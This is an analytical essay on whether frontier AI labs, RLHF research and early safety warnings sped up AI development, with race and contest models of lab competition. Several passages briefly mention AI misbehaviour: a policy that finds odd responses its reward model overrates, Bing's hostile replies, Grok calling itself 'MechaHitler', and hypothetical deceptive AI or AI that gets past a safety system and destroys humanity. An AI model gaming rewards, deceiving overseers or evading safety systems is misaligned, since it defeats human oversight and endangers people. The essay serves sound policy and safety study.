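OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically take effect once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

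No other frontier company had promised so publicly to give up the race, but OpenAI's promise applies only if a rival is near success, ahead of OpenAI and safe enough to deserve help. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. If two companies are about level, each may think it will finish first, and then neither would have a reason to stop, even if both had made the same promise. Companies are under the most pressure to cut corners on safety in a close race, but the promise works best when one developer is so far ahead that the other has little to lose by giving up.

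The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the "cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The closer OpenAI stays to the cutting edge, the less likely it is to fall behind a rival and have to stop competing.

By late 2026 the clause could plausibly apply. Anthropic's models were about level with OpenAI's, and OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher was less than two years away. OpenAI could answer that such a researcher would not be AGI in the charter's sense, or that Anthropic was neither clearly ahead nor a project it would trust. Nobody outside OpenAI can overrule those judgments, and the company kept competing.

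In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this clause and its limit on investors' returns as protections against a reckless race. OpenAI dropped the limit when it converted its business into a more ordinary company, a change completed in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gioino (2026) found in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation could happen in a close race, where the charter's clause would not apply. But Altman did not say what would trigger it, and he did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

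### Anthropic and the race to the top

Amodei and the others who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had already helped to speed up the field. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a model learns). GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Critics say that Amodei pushed for a model that large when some colleagues wanted to grow more gradually, and that the papers showed every competitor what to do next. He apparently expected OpenAI to use the resulting lead to make its models safe before selling them, but the company sold access to GPT-3 within months.

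The group also had a reason to leave quickly, since the scaling laws implied that reaching the frontier would keep getting more expensive. Anthropic said in its early years that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, and it kept its first model for internal safety research instead of releasing it. By April 2023 it was telling investors that it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. That year it offered a model that could take in far more text at once than ChatGPT, and in 2024 it was the first large developer to release a model that could operate a computer's screen and mouse.

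Anthropic's theory of how this would make AI safer is the "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that other companies could adopt Anthropic's published safety methods. Good practices would attract talented people, so competitors would have to match them to recruit. Detailed reports on risk would help the public oversee the industry. He says the aim was to make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic didn't exist, and insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

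That is the right comparison, and it makes the argument testable in principle. Let Δt be the time by which Anthropic brings dangerous capabilities forward, and let v be the amount by which each extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of catastrophe. If better practices across the industry reduce that chance by b, Anthropic makes the world safer only if

b > v × Δt

Suppose a year of preparation lowers the risk from AI by four percentage points, and Anthropic speeds up AI development by six months. The race to the top then has to cut the risk by more than two points to make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about how much extra time would help, since it matters little to someone who doubts that anybody would use it well.

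Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks its record vindicates the strategy. His admission about acceleration is significant because he has strong reason to deny it, although he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

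In a footnote to the essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't in front, just less powerfully. This weakens the case for leading, because Anthropic could have stayed somewhat behind and kept part of the benefit while speeding up AI development less. Whether that would have been better depends on how quickly its influence fades as it falls behind, and he gives no evidence on this.

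Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has seen this many times and is well placed to notice it. But he names neither the companies nor the practices, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also has an obvious stake in the conclusion.

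Dated examples of copying would be more convincing. The best candidate is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised to add protections as its models reached certain levels of danger. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. This order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were pressing all the companies for such policies at the time. The British government had asked for them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so the others might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. In 2026 Anthropic gave independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. This order also fits, but a recommendation doesn't show that any competitor changed its behaviour.

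### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever stayed at OpenAI when Amodei's group left. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and in June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would free it from customers, product deadlines and much of the pressure that had changed OpenAI. That removed one reason to hurry, but the founders still announced that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Within three months of its founding, the company had raised $1 billion.

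Even so, this is the weakest of the critics' examples. The company sold nothing in its first year and published almost none of its methods, so competitors had little to copy. It drew money and skilled people into the race to superintelligence, but they might otherwise have gone to another frontier company and had the same effect there.

In 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and he later started xAI to compete with it. OpenAI dates the founding to March 2023, the same month Musk signed an open letter asking every developer to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He defended xAI by saying that the existing companies could not be trusted and that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would have reason to keep humans around, because they are an interesting part of it. xAI gave the other companies one more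 well-funded rival, and Musk had not made its development conditional on anyone else's restraint.

### How much the five histories prove

The record of five out of five is weaker evidence than it looks because the cases are closely connected. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI to oppose it, and founded xAI to oppose OpenAI. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both came out of OpenAI. The founders had read many of the same books and hired from the same small group of researchers.

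A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this matters. If something has happened in each of n independent trials, and every possible frequency seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five independent companies all sped up AI, the chance that the next one will too is 6/7, or about 86%. If the five count as only two independent cases, the chance falls to 75%, and if they count as one, to 67%. The formula is too simple for this subject, and this use of it assumes that all five sped up AI, which is doubtful for Safe Superintelligence. Still, it shows that adding related companies to the list strengthens the argument much less than it seems to.

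People founded most of these companies because they distrusted whoever was ahead, so each attempt to create a careful leader gave someone else a reason to start a competitor. This suggests that a founder who hopes to hold a lead and use it carefully should expect others not to trust them with it. That conclusion is narrower than the one critics draw, but the evidence supports it better.

The list also leaves out everyone who had similar fears but never reached the frontier. Some did theoretical research, worked for non-profits or started small companies that never trained a large model. Suppose fifty groups had set out to make AI safe, and only the five that reached the frontier had sped up AI. Critics who looked only at the frontier would count five out of five, though the other 45 groups had not sped it up. Choosing only companies at the frontier largely guarantees this result, because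 a company can hardly get there without developing capabilities quickly.

The founders' plans required them to be at the frontier, where they could influence competitors or take their time over safety. Groups that did no harm because they never got that far therefore offer no reassurance about such plans.

The most serious gap in the argument is that it doesn't show these companies caused AI to speed up. AI sped up after they appeared, but chips were also getting cheaper and Google had published the design of the transformer in 2017, so some of the progress would have come anyway. For OpenAI, the evidence goes beyond timing. Google's leaders had the researchers, the chips and the design, yet even after GPT-3 they turned down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds after ChatGPT. Since they were the same people with the same technology, ChatGPT's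 success probably caused the change. Large investors in China also held back until ChatGPT came out. Critics who say OpenAI brought such a product forward by several years are guessing at the number of years, but OpenAI probably did bring it forward.

The evidence that the other companies affected the timing of AI progress is weaker. Nobody knows how many of DeepMind's researchers would have done similar work at Google Brain. Anthropic's founders affected the timing most clearly while they were still at OpenAI, so the company's own effect is harder to separate from theirs. xAI was founded after the boom had begun.

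The five histories come close to an experiment that changes the leaders and keeps the situation the same. The companies had different heads and legal forms, from a subsidiary to a charity, and nearly all of them came to need enormous sums for chips. This suggests that the situation itself drives acceleration. But the experiment calls for leaders with a range of views, and these founders agreed on the most important point, that AGI was possible fairly soon and that they should be among the people building it. Leaders who believed that might have raced in almost any situation.

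### Whether the companies made AI safer

Some of the harshest criticism has come from people who share the founders' fears. In 2022 critics compared the field to a world in which environmentalists and oil companies belonged to one friendly community and campaigners regularly left to run coal mines. They pointed out that people in the safety movement kept founding and investing in the companies they feared. More recent critics have called Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. They concede that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI, but think this is too low a standard and that no safety work at the company could make up for the time lost.

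People who credit the companies with raising standards argue that without them, companies whose leaders dismissed the danger might have reached the frontier somewhat later, with more powerful chips and no safety teams. Even some of the 2022 critics hesitated to attack the companies for this reason. Public shaming would most hurt the companies most responsive to criticism, and would give the lead to the others. A careful developer who succeeds in 2040 might be better than a careless one who succeeds in 2044. But if the delay were thirty years, safety research might advance so far that the later date would be much better.

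Much of the dispute therefore depends on how safety research makes progress. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. If that is generally true, a delay without frontier models to study would be less useful than it appears, and it would matter more that people worried about safety work at the frontier. Others think the central problems are theoretical, or that nobody can solve them for systems of this kind, so they doubt that this work makes up for the time lost to faster development. The two groups could agree on what the companies did and still disagree about whether their founders were right to start them.

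## Whether safety research and public warnings speed AI up

Critics blame the founders of frontier companies for bringing advanced AI closer, but also researchers whose safety methods made models easier to sell and writers whose warnings about superintelligence gave readers the idea of building it. Most of these people wanted AI to arrive more safely, and many wanted it to arrive later.

### How a safety method became a product

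A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, because both patterns are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to respond in ways people prefer. The version OpenAI developed before ChatGPT has three steps:

1. People write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
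2. The model writes several responses to each request, and people choose the ones they like best. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score.
3. The first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the second step, the scores r have to fit people's choices according to this formula:

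P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, people are expected to prefer each one half the time. With a one-point lead, they are expected to choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, 88%. The third step usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from the version produced by the first step, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to find odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

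In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. He expected people to train future AI systems by judging their actions, and to have difficulty once the consequences were too complicated to judge. He wanted to study ways around that problem, such as having other AI systems help the judges, but first he needed a basic version of RLHF that worked.

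Customers also wanted models that do what they are asked. Someone who asks for a summary will pay for a model that writes one, but not for a model that might continue the request instead. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred the responses of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred write in *Automation and Its Discontents* that RLHF and similar techniques have arguably been crucial to the commercial success of AI.

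### How much RLHF sped AI up

Christiano published his assessment two months after ChatGPT came out. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

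He gave several reasons for this low estimate. Imitation alone, the first of the three steps, worked nearly as well. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. Other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have made people underestimate AI for longer, so spending would have risen later and more abruptly.

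*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared on the forum LessWrong, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

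Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that such an increase was plausible and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate for the release of ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI spending, which would raise Christiano's one to two weeks to three to ten. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between the companies, but put no number on it. Google's change of course after ChatGPT suggests that this was a serious possibility.

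These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough comparison. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from RLHF.

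Habryka's best evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It soon became notorious for hostile replies. He argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with something it couldn't sell. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

A cleaner test would sell the same model through the same interface at the same price, with and without RLHF, and compare the revenue. Someone would still have to estimate how much sooner AGI arrives for each extra billion dollars, and Christiano and Habryka could only guess at that. A few weeks is therefore a reasonable central estimate for ChatGPT's effect, but the evidence doesn't rule out several months.

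Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF achieved nothing for safety if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. Still, the commenter had a point, because someone who discounts the harm of RLHF on the grounds that others would have developed it should discount the benefits in the same way.

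### Safety research that leaves capabilities alone

Some safety research may not speed AI up at all. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the gains in general ability that safety research produces as a side effect, and recommends that researchers measure both safety and general ability. It cites anomaly detection, which helps a model recognise unfamiliar inputs, as a success because researchers have improved it without making models much more capable overall.

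*Safetywashing* (2024) applied a similar idea to safety tests. It combined common chat models' scores on many capability tests into a single measure, which accounted for about 70% of the differences in those scores, and found that results on many safety tests closely followed this measure. A company can raise its score on such a safety test just by training a bigger model, and then present the result as progress on safety.

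This method would miss most of what people dispute about RLHF. Habryka complained that RLHF made existing abilities possible to sell and so attracted investment. A test of the model's abilities would not detect that investment, which could speed up the field even if the model's scores stayed the same.

### The argument that safety work raises the danger

In *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work can be harmful even if nobody makes money from it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall, so a friend who cares about her should refuse.

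Their argument about AI has the same premises. A safety failure, by which they mean an event that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen. The more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. It follows that people who want to avoid harm shouldn't provide such measures.

A small model shows how this could happen. Suppose AI has a chance p of failing each year, and the damage a failure would do grows by a factor g each year. Taking the damage from a failure in the first year as one unit, the expected damage at the first failure is

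D = p / (1 − (1 − p)g)

as long as (1 − p)g is less than one. If the damage grows by half each year and the yearly chance of failure is 50%, D is 2. If better safety cuts the chance to 40%, D rises to 4. Safety work has doubled the expected damage.

But this counts only the first failure. If development continues after each failure, the expected damage over five years is about 6.6 units with a 50% yearly chance of failure and 5.3 with a 40% chance, so safety work helps. The argument works only if an early failure stops AI development or makes people much more careful. Cappelen and his co-authors discuss a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it's obviously right to save it. They reply that later AI disasters are less certain than the terrorist's plans and that an early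 one might lead to precautions, but concede that the balance is complicated.

The premise that failure is certain is also doubtful. *AI Safety* defends it by arguing that safety depends on fallible people, that near-perfect reliability gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even if safety usually keeps up with danger, it will sometimes fall behind. These are good reasons to expect failures over a long enough period, but not to expect that every failure will be worse than the last. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the paper complained that the argument assumes its conclusion. They also complained that it overlooks pausing, which would limit how powerful AI becomes before a failure and which many people concerned about AI consider the most important safety measure.

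Most of this argument concerns damage rather than timing. It bears on acceleration mainly through a remark near the end of the paper that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so become dangerous sooner. The researcher Wei Dai makes a related case in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He argues that company leaders and officials will hesitate to deploy an AI with a problem they can understand, so solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on problems they can't see. He would rather have researchers make the hidden problems visible.

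One commenter objected that leaders don't stop when they see a problem. About a week after xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If visible problems don't slow anyone down, solving them can't speed up development by removing a reason to stop. Dai's argument is strongest for problems that would put off paying customers, as Bing's hostile replies might have.

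Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe a different way safety work can do harm. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody restricts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can lower the chance of a ban, and that people who favour a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. They admit that the effect is hard to estimate and may be negligible for any given accident.

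In reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone is justified in making serious accidents more likely for an uncertain benefit. They also argue that the strategy may not work, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. They would rather use anger over jobs lost to automation to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they don't support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They add that protests over automation have usually only delayed it, with exceptions such as New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

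Any of these arguments needs a comparison with what would happen without the safety work. Kirk-Giannini makes this point in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replying to the philosopher Inchul Yum, who argued that making AI easier to control mainly helps people who would misuse it. His example is better surveillance, which would come from advances in computer vision whether or not anyone solved alignment, and so shouldn't count against alignment research. For simplicity, he assumes that AI would otherwise progress at its normal rate. That is fair for his purpose, but if RLHF sped AI up, the comparison also has to include the lost time.

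### Warnings that attracted builders

People who claim that warnings sped up AI usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to take the danger of superintelligence seriously. On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the text reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people would discuss it, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

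Altman knew first-hand why he helped found OpenAI, so he is a better witness on that than on DeepMind. He also had a motive to exaggerate, because Yudkowsky had been publicly criticising companies like his. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. That introduction may have made the company possible, or it may only have saved the founders a few months of looking for money elsewhere.

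Amodei's career shows that warnings can lead the same person both to work on safety and to advance AI. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence, held before Amodei worked in technology. By 2017 he was working mainly on safety at OpenAI, where he feared an arms race and hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI developers to prevent one. He also helped build GPT-3 and later founded Anthropic.

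Alexander wants to refute the theory that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products or keep out competitors. The early date of Amodei's concern is strong evidence that it was sincere, and it is also what we would expect if warnings had drawn him into the industry. Sincere warnings can attract investors just as cynical ones can, because a technology that might overpower humanity also sounds capable of a great deal of profitable work.

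But the same warnings also helped create safety teams, a research field and a public that takes the risk seriously. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. About 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. The employees who called for pacing in 2026 drew on ideas that a handful of writers had once defended almost alone. Defenders of the early warnings add that the public more readily believes in the danger when the heads of AI companies acknowledge it.

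The survey shows that many researchers are worried, but not why. Some may worry because they read the warnings, and others because they saw what the models could do. Concern delays AI only if it leads somebody to slow down. A safety team might make a model less dangerous without delaying it, or its work might help sell the model, as RLHF did.

Separating the two effects would require knowing what particular founders and funders would have done if they had never encountered these ideas, and how much later others would have done the same work. Letters and investment records from the time would be better evidence than tweets written after a company had succeeded. It would also require knowing which rules or company decisions resulted from the warnings, and how long these delayed development. In a survey experiment, researchers could show some people a warning and compare their interest in AI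 careers and regulation with that of people who hadn't seen it. But this would probably miss the most important effect, because the early acceleration came from a few unusual people, and one future founder could have more influence than thousands of ordinary readers.

The answer also depends on the period studied. The warnings reached founders in the early 2010s, but broad public concern came only after ChatGPT, so a study that ended in 2020 would have found much of the acceleration the warnings caused and little of their benefit. New warnings probably attract fewer builders than the early ones did, because investors and engineers already know that AI could be powerful.

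## Why competing companies move faster than they would together choose

A company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. If every company avoids delays for this reason, all of them may develop AI faster than any of them wants.

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race to build a powerful AI or hold back. If either races, one of them will build it. The AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case both companies lose 180 points. Otherwise, the company that built it gains 20 points and the other loses 20. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. If both hold back, neither gains or loses points. The table shows the average result for each company, with A's first.

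| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| A races | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −9 by racing and −28 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get −9 each, although each would have gotten 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

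The outcome depends on the numbers, however. The payoffs follow the structure in a LessWrong essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. With these payoffs, racing against a rival who holds back is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. Mutual restraint can then also be stable, as it sometimes is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar choice for two countries. It finds that both countries may accelerate even when they think the disadvantages of doing so outweigh the advantage of being first. But because the game has only two speeds and doesn't model time, it can't show how much sooner AI arrives because of competition.

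### A race that teams win by cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the first well-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

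Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team relaxes its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se on average. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams therefore mean fewer precautions. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, while the benefit of getting slightly ahead stays the same.

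Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1. In this case, the best possible team is two points more capable than the worst, a team can gain one point by dropping every precaution, and losing is as bad for a team as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
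|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Frontier companies know a good deal about each other's public models and much less about the internal ones, so they fall somewhere between the last two rows.

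There are exceptions to both results. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. When capability matters little and the teams don't much mind losing, making everyone's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

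Abraham and colleagues object that this model leaves out the incentives behind teams' decisions to invest. The model also leaves out timing. Some team always wins, and the teams' choices affect which one wins and how safely, but not when.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three equal companies during a "takeoff period." The period begins when AI can fully automate the programming behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months. The company uses 5% of it for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. At full speed, capability research takes up 50% of computing power, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe during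 it is 75%.

With x as a percentage and T as the length of the takeoff period in months, the model's formula for the arrival date comes to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

Cutting research from 50% to 25% adds only about four months, because research has diminishing returns and a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

A powerful AI model adds risk every month it is in use, and each step up to a more capable model adds further risk because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research cuts all later danger by about 8%. Gan's calculation adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe into a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a 75% chance.

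The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of takeoff lowers H. An extra month gives researchers more time to learn before each dangerous step, but it also adds a month of exposure to the models that already exist. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so V is a little over 0.08, or 8% a month. If all three companies took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

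In the main case, V gets smaller as companies slow down, because earlier months of delay have already removed much of the danger. How long a company waits therefore depends on how large V must be for the company to think another month of delay is worthwhile.

### Why a racing company refuses the delay

A month of delay costs a racing company more than it would cost the industry as a whole, because the company may lose its place. In Gan's model the companies compete for a commercial prize Π, and company n wins it with probability

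p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N))

where T_n is the month in which company n finishes, N is the number of companies, and κ sets how much an early finish helps. Economists call this a logit contest. If κ is 0, the prize is a lottery. If κ is very large, whoever finishes first almost certainly wins. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, against a third if all three are level.

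Each company also has a value B that it keeps whether or not it wins. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys everything for all of them. The companies discount the future at a rate r, which is 0.25% a month. A company weighing one more month of delay then faces this calculation:

1. The delay makes only the company's own models safer. Each company's models cause 1/N of the industry's danger, so the delay lowers H by V/N.
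2. The delay costs r, because the company gets its reward a month later.
3. The delay also lowers the company's chance of the prize. With three level companies, a month's delay lowers it by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan sets the prize at three times B, so the company expects a third of 3B plus B, or 2B in total. Losing 1.7% of 3B costs it 0.05B, which is 2.5% of what it expects.

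In general the cost in the last step is κ(N−1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Under a common rule, all the companies wait together. The delay lowers H by the full V and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the month is worthwhile if

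V ≥ r

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company will delay only if V is at least 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. Under a shared rule, V needs to be only 0.25%, one thirty-third as much. A month of delay worth between those two figures would benefit all three companies, but none would take it alone.

### How much faster the companies go

The table shows Gan's calculations for three companies. The common rule sets the single research share for all three that maximises their combined payoff.

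| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies choose separately, but the prize is a lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule would make the takeoff period almost four times as long. But 0.06% is close to a ban on capability research, and the 69-month figure is also based on the assumption that computing power keeps doubling throughout, growing almost 3,000-fold. If only a year's delay were politically possible, most of the benefit would be lost.

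How much of the improvement comes from removing the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. In the lottery row, the contest is removed first, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, or 91% of the 69 points that a common rule would. If each company first had to count all the danger from its own research, instead of a third, research would already slow to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reason to hurry. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%.

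The gap also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing company then refuses any month worth less than 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's threshold. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8% and cuts research to 0.72%. The arrival formula then gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. On average, the contest accounts for 44% of the improvement, slightly less than the companies' disregard for most of the danger.

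Better safety research speeds up the race in this model, though not in the way RLHF did, by making models easier to sell. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would gain less from delay, so they would raise capability research from 50% to 61% and finish about a month sooner, which would leave the chance of catastrophe at 66%. Safety work still helps on balance, because faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain across the cases Gan tried.

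The same thing happens if every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Capability research rises to take up the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to slow development very little.

### The racing speed was an assumption

None of this proves that competition sets the pace of AI, because Gan assumed that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then solved for the κ that would make them choose exactly that share. The other figures, the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies, come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project's forecasters said they were "highly uncertain" about how fast and how dangerous takeoff would be, and gave the figures "for the sake of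 example".

V at 50% research is about 8.25%. Discounting and the neglected danger account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so κ is set to make the contest supply the other 7.5. This guarantees that the model matches the racing speed. The model shows how competition could produce such a race and how large the incentive would have to be, but it would fit equally well if companies were hurrying for some other reason.

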